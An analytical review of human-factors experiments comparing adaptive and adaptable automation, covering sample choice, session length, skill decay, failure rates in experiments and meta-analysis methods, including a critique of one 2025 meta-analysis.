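Thropp and colleagues also conclude that students did better when they could not choose the level of automation. They measured performance with d′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as a person gets better at telling targets from other signals. The computer was right 90 per cent of the time, so a student who accepted all its answers would have scored about 2.6. Students who could choose the level and had to watch and listen at once averaged only 1.25 for their final answers on the lines. Many evidently did not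 use the computer when it would have helped, or overruled it when it was right.

The comparison between having a choice and not having one is less secure because it uses two experiments with different people. The averages for students with a choice also seem to include answers they gave before seeing the computer's suggestion, which would make those students look worse. No condition was adaptive, so the results cover only adaptable and static automation.

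People's confidence and their wish for control may matter too, but the direct comparisons provide little evidence on either. In the AutoCAMS experiment, people who used the adaptable system felt more confident afterwards, but this does not show that confident people perform better with it. Some of Melman's drivers preferred the version that helped them less, so letting people choose their favourite scheme may please them without improving their performance.

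Any of these traits could also make professionals differ from students as a group, since employers select and train people for particular abilities. The two groups can differ in age and sex too. Thropp's students were about 22 years old and mostly women, while Di Flumeri's controllers were all men and on average 45. A simple comparison between such groups would mix the effects of these differences with those of expertise.

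### Professionals on a desktop task

Researchers can answer part of the objection to student samples by recruiting professionals, as Vogl and colleagues did with Army pilots. But their pilots worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which non-pilots can learn quickly. A pilot can use her general habits of monitoring and multitasking there, but not much of what she knows about flying. The task has no crew, passengers or aircraft that responds as she expects. Her results on this desktop task may not show which scheme she would do better with in a cockpit.

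An experiment needs at least three groups to separate the effect of the participants from the effect of the task. A group of students and a group of professionals would do the same desktop task with both adaptive and adaptable automation, to show whether expertise changes which scheme ranks higher. A second group of professionals would use both schemes in a realistic simulator, to show whether the task changes the ranking. A fourth group, students in a realistic simulator, is impractical for most jobs because they would need years of training to run a nuclear plant or direct air traffic, and would then no longer be ordinary students.

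The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already collects data from licensed operators in controlled experiments at Halden and in training scenarios. One of its programmes also gathers data on nuclear tasks from both novices and people with operating experience. Researchers could add an adaptive and an adaptable version of the same task to a programme of this kind, which would cost far less than recruiting professionals for a separate experiment.

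## Short sessions and change over time

The pilots in the Army experiment were experienced, but they used each kind of handoff for only 20 minutes. Even professionals are new to the system a study tests. The direct comparisons ranged from a few nine-minute drives to a four-hour test, while a pilot or plant operator may work with the same automation for years.

Change over time matters to a designer choosing between adaptive and adaptable automation only if it affects the two systems differently. If a month of practice lowered workload by ten points with both systems, a short experiment would overstate workload after practice but still rank the systems correctly.

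### What changes within an hour

In the gearbox experiment, Berretta and colleagues timed the robot's part of all four assemblies, and the results show that people learned both the task and the automation.

With the static robot, the average time fell from 480 seconds in the first assembly to 429 in the second, then stayed between 430 and 440. This robot always moved at the same speed, so the gain probably came from participants learning the task. For example, they may have misplaced fewer parts, and a misplaced part could stop the robot.

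With the adaptable robot, the average time fell much further, from 489 seconds to 364 and then to about 335. Most participants soon set the robot to full speed, so they had learned to use the buttons as well as to build a gearbox.

The adaptive robot's time fell from 413 seconds to 298 and then to about 285. Participants may have learned to keep their distance, since the robot moved faster when they were farther away. Berretta and colleagues suggest that people who understood this rule could control the speed indirectly. If so, an adaptive system can become partly adaptable as its operators learn how to trigger its changes.

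The adaptive robot's lead over the adaptable one shrank from 76 seconds in the first assembly to 50 in the last. By then both groups' times had levelled off, so a few more assemblies would probably not have put the adaptable robot ahead. The three groups did not differ reliably in how their times changed (p = .08), so the narrowing may be due to chance.

Assembly times levelled off after the first assembly, but participants still rated the third and fourth assemblies as less demanding than the second. Researchers who check only that performance is stable may therefore start measuring workload too early.

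The adaptable group reported the highest demands, but the gap had narrowed by the last assembly. Berretta and colleagues suggest that adjusting the robot adds demands mainly while the system is new. This is plausible, but the groups may have converged because their ratings could hardly fall any further. By the last assembly, the average rating across all groups had fallen to 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1.

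### Novelty and fatigue

When a system is new, people may press a switch out of curiosity or watch the automation more closely than they would after a month. What the researchers tell them about it can also shape their first ratings. Before anyone had worked with the gearbox robot, the adaptive group trusted it most and the static group least. After four assemblies, an hour of work, the difference had nearly disappeared, with average trust at 4.6 out of 5 for the adaptive robot and 4.4 for each of the others. The early difference seems to have come mostly from what participants were told about the robot.

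Fatigue makes performance worse while learning makes it better, so scores can stay steady over a four-hour test even when both are happening. Researchers can separate the two effects by testing people again after a rest, because fatigue should lift and most of the learning should remain.

Fatigue could also change which scheme works better. With adaptable automation, a tired operator may not notice that she is falling behind and may switch it on too late. But an adaptive system can make things worse if its rule returns work to people whose brain signals suggest low engagement. That may help someone who is bored, but not someone who is exhausted after a night shift.

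In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) examined whether workload, fatigue, trust and engagement predict how well a person takes over when automation misses a conflict between aircraft. Participants in an air traffic control simulation rated these states at intervals. They resolved missed conflicts faster when the automation normally did less of the work.

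That result probably arose because participants with more automation had lost track of the traffic, which can happen within minutes. It does not show a loss of skill, because manual skill at separating aircraft fades over months. A single session cannot measure how much it fades.

### How the ranking could reverse

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose operators rate their workload from 0 to 100. An adaptable system starts at 60, because they have to learn when to switch, and eventually settles at 40. An adaptive system starts at 50 and settles at 45, because some of its shifts still interrupt people. With either system, half of the remaining extra workload disappears with every four hours of use:

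workload after t hours = settled level + (starting level − settled level) × 0.5^(t/4)

The last column of the table shows what would happen if the adaptable system settled at 46 instead of 40.

| Hours of use | Adaptive | Adaptable, settling at 40 | Adaptable, settling at 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 49.2 | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 53.0 |
| 8 | 46.3 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
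| 40 | 45.0 | 40.0 | 46.0 |

If workload with the adaptable system settles at 40, the two curves cross after about 6 hours and 20 minutes. One-hour or four-hour experiments would then favour the adaptive system, while people who had used both for a working week would report less workload with the adaptable one. If it settles at 46, the curves never cross and the ranking from the short experiments is correct.

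A designer needs to know which of these two cases applies, but a short experiment can't settle it. After an hour, the two versions of the adaptable system differ by one point. With 12 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, a group's average typically varies by about 6 points by chance.

Which system performs better could also change over time. An adaptive system may do badly at first because its changes in automation surprise people, then improve as they learn what triggers them. It may also start well and get worse, because operators who never have to decide anything stop paying attention.

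How passive operators become probably depends on whether the adaptive system returns work to them. Monitoring often declines under automation, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittent return of control to the operator as one known way to prevent this. An adaptive system that regularly returns a task could therefore keep people alert, as the ten minutes of manual monitoring did in Hilburn and colleagues' experiment, but a system that only takes work away would not.

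### How soon choosing becomes routine

The argument that adaptable automation improves with time assumes that choosing a setting is hard work at first. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pooled five experiments in which 154 people ran a computer simulation of a complex workplace and could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95 per cent had a clear favourite level, which they used more than half the time. Most switched rarely, and usually to a level close to their current one.

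The effort of choosing may fall quickly, perhaps within the first session. Short experiments would then be fairer to adaptable automation than the invented curves suggest, because the steep part of its curve would already be over.

People who seldom switch levels may have found one that suits them, or they may have found switching too much trouble. In the second case, they might switch more after a few weeks, when it takes less thought. The operators mostly preferred intermediate levels to the highest and lowest ones. Someone who settles on an intermediate level still does part of the task and so gets some practice, but may get almost none at the highest level.

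An operator who picks one level of automation and stays there is, in practice, working with static automation. In a short experiment, adaptable automation may therefore look better or worse mainly because of the level people happened to pick early.

### Trust that does not keep up

Trust can lag far behind changes in automation's reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 80 people worked with automation that became either more or less reliable during the experiment. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between blocks (p = .29) or between the two groups (p = .82).

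*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* describes a similar experiment in which participants learned immediately how well they had done. Their performance changed with the automation's reliability. Their trust instead depended on how reliable the automation had been at the start, and it fell in both groups.

The lack of change in trust makes the ratings harder to use, even though stable trust is easy to measure. If trust depends on the first few blocks, an adaptive system whose trigger misfires early could get low trust ratings even if it worked well for the rest of the session. Neither experiment tested whether operators would still distrust the system because of this six months later.

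The gearbox participants' trust did change within the hour, mostly in the static group, which began with the least trust. They were meeting a physical robot for the first time, so they may have had more to learn. A difference in trust after one session is poor evidence of how much people will trust a system in the long run.

### Months without practice

In a 2016 study, Chavaillaz, Wastell and Sauer had people return to a simulated process plant with adaptable support after a break of about eight months. Performance, workload and trust were much the same as in the first session, but participants were less confident that they could manage the system.

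This is encouraging for adaptable automation, but the study had no adaptive condition for comparison. The sample was also small, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected. More importantly, participants spent the eight months away from the system instead of using it daily. The study could therefore show what they forgot about the system, but not whether they would become complacent with it or lose manual skill while the computer did the work.

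Research on surgical training gives some idea of how fast manual skill fades, although it did not involve automation. In *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, one group of trainees kept practising at home after a suturing course and the other did not. The median time for the task was about 200 seconds in both groups after the course. Six months later, it was 189 seconds with practice and 309 without.

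The trainees who stopped had taken 611 seconds before the course, so they had lost about a quarter of their gain in speed. They lost more of their gain in technique, about 70 per cent. On a rating scale where lower is better, their median went from 34 before the course to 20 after it, then rose to 30 six months later.

*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports a similar difference between speed and quality. A year after training, novices regained their post-training speed with one further attempt. Their quality score also improved on that attempt but remained below its post-training level (p = .002).

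An experiment that measured only speed, after a short warm-up, would therefore have missed much of the loss. The participants were novices who had just learned the skill. A pilot with thousands of hours would probably lose it more slowly, and most automation leaves people some practice. The studies are weaker evidence for how fast a professional's skill would fade than for the difference in how speed and quality fade.

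*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) presents a formal model of a person who backs up an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and who has to keep practising to stay good at finding errors. In the model, better automation can leave the person less prepared to take over.

| Automated checker | Share of practice kept | Detection while it works | When it stops | Ten periods later |
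|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

An experiment run while the checkers were working would rank the most informative one first. If that checker stopped working after a long period of use, it would rank last and would still be last ten periods later. These results come from the model's assumptions, not from observations of people, so they show that such a reversal is possible but not that it is common.

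The model also separates how often a checker is unavailable from how long each interruption lasts. Two checkers can work for the same share of the time while one has many short interruptions and the other a few long ones, and people need different preparation for each. The same distinction matters when comparing adaptive and adaptable automation. An operator who tracks by hand for ten minutes every day might have a similar total to one who does so for a single week each year, but probably not similar skill. Researchers who follow operators for months would need to record when manual work happened as well as how much.

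Adaptive automation could have an advantage here, because designers can make it return work when the operator has time to spare. The Army review by Vogl and colleagues describes reducing automation at such times to keep pilots engaged. With adaptable automation, the pilot has to choose to practise, and she may not bother on a long, quiet flight. But she may also choose moments when a mistake would do no harm, which a workload trigger cannot detect. Neither argument has much evidence yet.

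### When a short test is enough

Overload is often short, so a ten-minute block can include several complete peaks. Vogl and colleagues expect that automation able to switch on quickly in an extreme event, when the pilot is compromised, would probably save lives and aircraft, a benefit that does not have to build up over months.

Short sessions can be defended for outcomes that begin and end within a peak in workload, such as tracking error, the time a fault goes unanswered, whether help arrived in time, and how hard the pilot found that minute. The participants must already have learned the task and the controls. Researchers can check this by testing whether scores and workload ratings have both stopped changing in the last practice blocks. Even this condition may be too strict for a very rare emergency. A pilot who meets one once in ten years never develops a routine for it, so a first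 encounter in a simulator may closely resemble a real one.

Short sessions are harder to defend for studying what happens after the peak of an emergency. A pilot who has used a system for ten years may have stopped checking the automation or lost some of her manual skill, and both matter if the computer returns control to her partway through the emergency. A short test can show whether an automatic trigger brings help sooner than a switch the pilot operates, but not how well such a pilot would fly once she had control again.

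In Melman and colleagues' study, each curve is over in seconds, so a nine-minute drive is a reasonable test of lane-keeping in curves. It is a weaker test of drivers' preferences. After a month, drivers who disliked a car that changed its own steering might no longer notice the changes, and those who enjoyed having a button might stop pressing it.

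## Artificial failure rates

Automation at work may run for months or years before it fails, but an experimental session with a pilot may last only forty minutes. To test whether the pilot would notice a failure, researchers have to cause one during the session, and they often cause several. This gives them something to measure, but it also teaches participants to expect failures, which changes how they behave.

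### Why automation fails so often in experiments

The 24 pilots in the Army experiment worked for 40 minutes each, or 16 hours in all. If a system failed once in every 1,000 hours of use, the researchers would have had to run the experiment more than 60 times, on average, to see one failure happen by itself.

Repeated failures also make each person's score more precise. A participant who encounters one failure either notices it or doesn't, so she can only score 0 or 100 per cent. With ten failures, she can score anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and researchers can compare her scores under two schemes.

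The automation's failure rate is usually a setting that researchers choose, as in the Army's version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. According to Vogl and colleagues, the basic version of OpenMATB, a free implementation of the same battery, lacks this setting, so researchers who use it unchanged can only test automation that never fails.

The automation made no errors in Hilburn's tracking experiment or Melman's driving experiment. In the Army experiment, it performed at only about 80 per cent. None of the three experiments had participants work for a long time with automation that then failed once.

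It is difficult to say how far the failure rates used in experiments are from those in real workplaces. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of occasions on which the automation could have failed. Accident reports give only the number of failures, and they leave out failures that had no consequences.

In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) studied how often pilots miss unexpected events. They had planned to use US accident reports, but the pilots eventually noticed the event in nearly all the relevant cases, so the reports could not provide a miss rate. They call the frequency of such events "exceedingly low" but give no figure.

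### When people do not expect a failure

Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies in realistic flight simulators. In each, something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway or a warning light coming on. Pilots missed 48 per cent of the events that were the first or only one in the experiment, and 29 per cent of those that came later.

The gap between first and later events came entirely from events outside the window, where pilots missed 50 per cent of first events and 23 per cent of later ones. Inside the cockpit, they missed 41 per cent of both. The cockpit result matters because automation failures usually appear on the instruments. Wickens and colleagues were surprised to find no difference there and suspected that other differences between the studies had hidden one.

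Such differences probably also inflated the gap outside the window. More of the first-event studies used a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel and tends to hold the pilot's gaze inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55 per cent of first events outside the window with this display and 33 per cent without it. The 33 per cent is much closer to the 23 per cent missed for later events. The statistical tests also treated every event as independent, although one pilot could contribute several.

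In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people monitor an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability was constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability detected far fewer failures than the others. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures efficiently whatever the reliability. So people missed failures when the automation behaved predictably and they had other tasks, conditions found in most cockpits.

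In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) reduced the number of failures to one. One group did tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together, a second did only engine monitoring, and a third did a simple watch-keeping task. People doing all three tasks detected the automation's single failure less well than people detected engine malfunctions under manual control.

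More people in the three-task group noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last 10. People who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods. A failure five minutes into a session is therefore an easier test than the same failure half an hour in, at least for people doing several tasks at once.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) extended the test over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand and monitored several automated displays, and the researchers tested whether they would catch a single failure. At realistic levels of reliability, people monitored very poorly, and they got worse with experience. The more reliable the system was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it.

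Participants monitored the most demanding displays worst. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to describe the same two studies, adds that performance on these displays kept falling with experience. Practice usually improves performance, but here it seems to have taught participants that checking was a waste of effort, as it was until the failure occurred.

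The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats attention as central to lapses in monitoring automation. A pilot who is busy with the radio and the fuel has good reason to check less often on a task the computer has always done correctly. Real crews have also missed unintended shifts of control. Wickens and colleagues cite an airliner that crashed in the Everglades after its autopilot disconnected without the crew noticing.

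People may stop using automation that fails often. According to slides on the National Academies website, people who trust automation too little ignore it or turn it off. Participants in an experiment with a high failure rate may therefore use the automation less, and check it more, than workers would.

### Frequent faults in the Idaho experiment

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested what happens when faults are common. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, and recruited 16 of its employees, only four of whom had experience of process control. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which they had to keep seven quantities, such as tank levels and concentrations, within set limits. They used four versions:

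- **Manual:** the operator set every valve, pump and heater.
- **Intermediate:** when a quantity was about to leave its range, the software proposed a correction, which the operator confirmed or dismissed.
- **Adaptable:** the operator could give any of four groups of tasks to the computer, though she could automate a later stage of the process only if the earlier stages were automatic too.
- **Automatic:** the computer ran everything, but the operator could take over any valve or pump.

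The experiment had no adaptive version, so it did not directly compare adaptive and adaptable automation. By the definitions used here, the automatic version was also partly adaptable, because the operator could take equipment back when she chose.

Each participant spent about ten hours on the experiment. On the training day, participants had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before they could continue. On each of the next four days, they did one 20-minute run with every version.

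Each run included two changes in customer orders and two faults. In a fault, the automation failed or a pump gradually delivered less without any direct warning. Participants had to notice the problem and correct the pump by hand, whichever version they were using. The table shows how many seconds per minute at least one quantity was out of range.

| Version | Minute before a change in orders | Minute after production resumed | Minute after a fault |
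|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

Across the four versions, the more the computer did, the better the plant ran normally and the worse it ran after a fault. A fault made almost no difference in the manual version, where people were already adjusting the pumps.

Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that adaptable automation came close to full automation in normal operation but was no better than the intermediate version after faults. An earlier version of the experiment, in which 101 students had an hour each, found no difference between the adaptable and intermediate versions.

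The averages are rough, since participants differed widely and Le Blanc and colleagues report no significance tests for them. After a fault, the best participant averaged 2 seconds out of range and the worst 35. One person had 23 safety shutdowns in 29 fault trials, probably close to half of all the shutdowns that followed faults. The researchers also don't report how much of the plant participants chose to automate in the adaptable version, so its 11.9-second average may mostly reflect that choice.

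Participants in this experiment had good reason to expect faults. Each encountered about 32, an average of one every ten minutes. The simulation also stopped three times in each run for a questionnaire that included a question about whether any equipment had malfunctioned in the past three minutes.

Participants also got better at handling faults. The average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 9.8, 9.0 and 8.1 seconds on the next three days. Bailey and Scerbo found the opposite trend when reliability was high and failures were rare. The tasks differed, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people learn from the failures they encounter.

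### How the failure rate can decide which scheme wins

*The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) sums up the lumberjack effect as automation helping when it is right and hurting when it fails. If so, whether adaptive or adaptable automation is better overall depends on how often the automation fails.

Suppose an adaptive scheme does better than an adaptable one by 1 unit on each routine occasion, perhaps because it saves the operator a decision. On each failure it does worse by 10 units, perhaps because an operator who did not order the last control shift is slower to realise that the computer has the task. These numbers are invented for illustration. If f is the failure rate, the adaptive scheme's average advantage per occasion is:

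(1 − f) × 1 − f × 10 = 1 − 11f

The two schemes do equally well when the failure rate f is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The adaptive scheme does better at lower rates and the adaptable scheme at higher ones.

Suppose an experiment has a failure rate of 20 per cent, and that the adaptive scheme gains 1 unit over the adaptable one on each routine occasion and loses 10 on each failure. Over 1,000 occasions, it gains 800 units and loses 2,000, finishing 1,200 behind. If the failure rate at work is assumed to be 0.1 per cent, it gains 999 and loses 10, finishing 989 ahead. The experiment would therefore lead a designer to choose the wrong scheme, even if its measurements were perfect.

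More generally, the break-even failure rate is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The loss probably grows as failures become rarer, because people are less ready for them. In the example, it would have to grow from 10 units to 999 before the adaptable scheme broke even at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. A loss that large relative to the gain is plausible in a cockpit, where the routine gain may be a little less effort and the loss may be the aircraft. A designer therefore needs to know how bad a failure would be as well as how often it happens.

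The Idaho averages allow the same calculation with measured values. This version treats the minute before a change in orders as ordinary running and leaves out the minutes during and just after the change. The table shows how the seconds out of range per minute vary with the share of minutes that follow a fault.

| Share of minutes after a fault | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
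| 0.1% | 5.90 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 5.89 | 2.32 | 1.91 | 1.85 |
| 15% | 5.89 | 2.58 | 2.47 | 2.68 |
| 20% | 5.88 | 2.84 | 3.02 | 3.50 |

Full automation has the lowest figure when up to about 11 per cent of the time follows a fault, the adaptable version when the share is between about 11 and 17 per cent, and the intermediate version above that. In the experiment, two minutes in every 20 followed a fault, or 10 per cent, so full automation and the adaptable version were almost tied.

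With 16 participants, the exact crossing points are unreliable. The bottom three rows differ by less than the participants did, and the 0.1 per cent row is based on the assumption that people who rarely met a fault would handle it as well as people who had met dozens. But the calculation shows that researchers could have made any of three versions look best by choosing the number of faults.

A ranking may have changed similarly in the simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled. Some of the pilots had a head-up display, which projects flight information onto a transparent screen in front of the window. Pilots missed fewer first events with the display (37 per cent) than without it (48 per cent), but they missed more later events with it (40 per cent) than without it (28 per cent).

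The difference on first events was not significant by itself, but the change between first and later events was (p < .02). The reversal may have occurred because the studies without a head-up display included those with the distracting highway in the sky. Still, a researcher who tested only repeated events would have concluded that the head-up display was a handicap, which the first-event data do not support.

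### One unannounced failure per person

The cleanest way to measure the response to a rare failure is to give each participant only one. Participants work with the adaptive or the adaptable scheme until they are used to it, the automation fails once without warning, and the researchers record who notices and how fast. The failure should come late, since the busy participants in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment were more likely to notice an early failure than a late one. Its timing should also vary between participants, in case they talk to each other.

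Nobody can be surprised by a first failure twice, so each person can test only one scheme. Researchers therefore lose the statistical power they would gain by comparing people with themselves. The result is also a yes or a no, which carries less information than a tracking error or a reaction time. For comparing two miss rates, p1 and p2, with average p̄, the usual formula is:

n per group = [z1 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z2 × √(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))]² / (p1 − p2)²

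With the same significance level as before and 80 per cent power, researchers need 58 people per group to tell a miss rate of 50 per cent from one of 75 per cent, and 388 per group to tell 50 from 60 per cent. With 12 per group, the size of the AutoCAMS groups, they would detect the difference between 50 and 75 per cent only about a quarter of the time.

If each of the 116 people worked for three one-hour sessions before the failure, the experiment would also take 348 hours of participants' time and yield 116 responses. The Idaho experiment took about 160 hours and yielded roughly 500 responses to faults. The experiment would be even harder to run with professionals, because 116 pilots is nearly five times as many as the Army experiment had.

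A single failure also raises a problem specific to adaptable automation. If the failure comes at a fixed time, some participants will be doing the task themselves, so they will have no failure to miss. Researchers could instead cause the failure only after the automation has been doing the task for a few minutes. They would then have to report separately how many participants never handed the task over, because avoiding the failure this way is a real benefit of adaptable automation, and dropping those participants from the analysis would hide it.

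The kind of failure matters too. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure of a decision aid after it had repeatedly worked correctly. They separated wrong advice, which people may follow, from missing advice, which people may not notice. Testing both kinds of failure under both adaptive and adaptable automation, with one failure per participant, would require four groups of 58.

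Researchers can collect more data from each participant without adding failures before the first one. They can record how often participants check the automated task throughout the hours when it works, and measure how far the task drifts before participants step in as well as whether they do. They can also add failures after the first and analyse them separately, which would show how much of the response depends on surprise.

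### Whether frequent failures give a conservative test

Defenders of high failure rates can reply that these rates make a test conservative, more likely to understate the problem of missed failures than to exaggerate it. Participants who have already met several failures are on guard, so if they still miss many, operators who have never met one will probably miss more.

This reasoning is sound for a claim about one system. The Idaho participants were prepared for faults, but under full automation they still let the plant stay out of range for 16.7 seconds in the minute after a fault. Operators who had not seen a fault for a year would be unlikely to do better. A finding that automation outperforms manual work overall, even when it fails one time in five, is also conservative, because its advantage would be larger with fewer failures.

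Even if people miss more failures when failures are rare, an experiment with frequent failures may not show which scheme is better, because surprise may harm performance under the two schemes by different amounts. In an invented example, people miss 30 per cent of frequent failures under the adaptive scheme and 40 per cent under the adaptable one, but they miss 65 and 50 per cent of first failures, respectively. Both rates rise, but the ranking reverses. No direct comparison has tested whether anything like this happens.

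Frequent failures probably affect the two schemes unequally, because an operator who has seen the automation fail can switch it off and do the task by hand under an adaptable scheme, but not under an adaptive scheme with forced shifts. The adaptable condition may therefore become close to manual control, the version least affected by faults in the Idaho experiment. At work, where the automation is nearly always right, the same operator may leave it on all day.

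Frequent failures can also favour an adaptive scheme. In Hilburn and colleagues' monitoring experiment, the system returned the task to participants who detected too few malfunctions. This trigger needs enough malfunctions to calculate a meaningful detection rate. If there is only one a year, the operator's score is either 0 or 100 per cent, and the system gets that score only after the failure it was supposed to prepare her for.

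Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when control shifted between them and the automation, whether a model or their own performance triggered the shifts. At realistic failure rates, failures would be too rare to trigger shifts based on how many a person missed, but a model could still trigger them.

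## The missing meta-analysis

A meta-analysis statistically averages the results of separate studies, so it can show a difference that small experiments would each miss alone. There seems to be no published meta-analysis comparing adaptive and adaptable automation. A general web search found only one paper presented as a meta-analysis of adaptive automation, and it does not compare the two. A full search of the research databases could still find a meta-analysis that does, especially one from 2026.

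### How a meta-analysis works

Experiments measure workload or performance on different scales, so the first step is to convert each result into the same unit, the standardised effect size d. Small samples make d slightly too large on average. Most meta-analysts therefore multiply it by a correction factor, which gives Hedges' g. For two groups with N people in total:

g = d × (1 − 3 / (4(N − 2) − 1))

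With 24 people the factor is about 0.97, so the correction matters only for very small studies.

The next step is to weight each study by its precision. The variance of d in a comparison of two groups is approximately:

v = (n1 + n2) / (n1 × n2) + d² / (2(n1 + n2))

The simplest kind of meta-analysis weights each study by 1/v, where v is the sampling variance of the study's effect estimate. An experiment with 120 people per group then counts about ten times as much as one with 12.

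This weighting assumes that every study estimates the same true difference, which is hard to believe when one study concerns a robot and another a cockpit. A random-effects model instead assumes that the true difference varies between settings, with a standard deviation called τ (tau), and gives each study the weight 1/(v + τ²). If τ is 0.4, the experiment with 120 people per group counts less than twice as much as the one with 12, because even a very precise result covers only one setting.

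Variation in the true difference is called heterogeneity. To measure it, researchers take each study's distance from the weighted average, square it, multiply it by 1/v and add up the results. If the studies differ only by chance, this sum, called Q, will on average equal the number of studies minus one. The statistic I² is the share of Q above that level:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of studies. An I² of 75 per cent means that about three-quarters of the variation between the results is not due to chance.

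A good meta-analysis also gives a prediction interval, the range in which the true difference in a new setting will probably lie. Designers usually need this more than the confidence interval around the average, because their system will be used in a new setting.

### Why counting significant results misleads

A simpler way to summarise studies is to count how many found a significant difference and in which direction. This method, called vote counting, works badly when the studies are small.

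Suppose the adaptable system is better by half a standard deviation, and ten teams each test it with 12 people per group. Each team has about a 22 per cent chance of a significant result, so about two of the ten will find one. A reviewer who only counts how many studies were significant will probably conclude that the systems are equally good. The chance that most of the ten studies are significant is about 1 per cent, and it falls further as more teams run experiments of the same size. A meta-analysis of the same ten studies would estimate the difference at about 0.5 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.76.

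In the gearbox experiment by Berretta and colleagues, people with the speed buttons found the task more demanding than the static group did, by 0.86 standard deviations, and more demanding than the smaller adaptive group did, by 0.84. Only the first difference was significant, so vote counting would record one difference and one null result for two effects of almost the same size.

### A meta-analysis of a different question

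*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a conference paper, pooled experiments published from 2000 to August 2025. Johnson started from 280 database records, read about 50 articles in full and kept 35. She estimated that adaptive automation improved task performance by a g of about 0.35 (interval 0.10 to 0.60) and safety-related measures by 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55), and reduced workload by 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75). She also estimated a gain in trust of 0.40 but gave no interval for it.

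Johnson counts a system as adaptive whether the system or its user changes the automation, and she compares all such systems with static automation or manual work. Her average therefore mixes what this report calls adaptive and adaptable automation. If both kinds had equal weight, her average workload reduction of 0.50 would be the same whether adaptive systems reduced workload by 0.8 and adaptable ones by 0.2, or the other way round.

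She coded who had authority over the changes and planned to compare subgroups where there were enough studies, but she gives no estimate for either kind of authority. Such a comparison would also have been imprecise. Even if each subgroup's average were as precise as her overall average, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 0.35 either way, and real subgroups would be smaller and less precise. Her advice that people should "keep the final say" therefore doesn't come from a pooled comparison.

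Readers cannot check the figures, because Johnson does not list the 35 studies. Her reference list has only 22 entries, including books and theoretical papers, so it omits at least 13 of the studies, including two that she cites by name for the workload result. She gives the wrong co-authors for the 2012 AutoCAMS experiment and describes its null result as coming from a low-stress setting, although participants also worked under noise. That experiment compared two adaptive systems with an adaptable one and had no static or manual condition, so it did not meet her own criteria for the analysis.

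Johnson writes that she reports Q and I², but neither appears in the paper. The confidence intervals allow a rough guess at how much the true effect varies between settings. If all 35 studies measured performance with 12 people per group, an interval as wide as hers would imply a τ of about 0.6, and the true effect in a new setting could be anywhere from about −1 to 1.7. If only 20 of the studies measured performance, the range would be about −0.5 to 1.2. Either way, flexible automation could make performance worse in some workplaces, even though the average effect is positive.

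The intervals for performance, safety and workload also all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which is odd because different numbers of studies presumably measured each outcome. The figures are approximate, so rounding may explain this. Until Johnson publishes her list of studies and their effect sizes, designers should not rely on the numbers.

### The nearest established synthesis

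The best-known pooled analysis in this area is the 2014 study behind the lumberjack effect. It covers 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, and it examines how automating more of the work affects people, regardless of who decides how much is automated.

Its method lies between vote counting and a standard meta-analysis. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, and again by how well people performed. Conditions that did not differ significantly got the same rank. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it over the experiments.

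| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when the person has to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers used ranks because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes, and dropping those papers would have left too few. With ranks, a nonsignificant result counts as no relation, however large the observed difference, and every experiment counts equally, whatever its size. The researchers acknowledged that this coarse coding may have led them to underestimate the trends.

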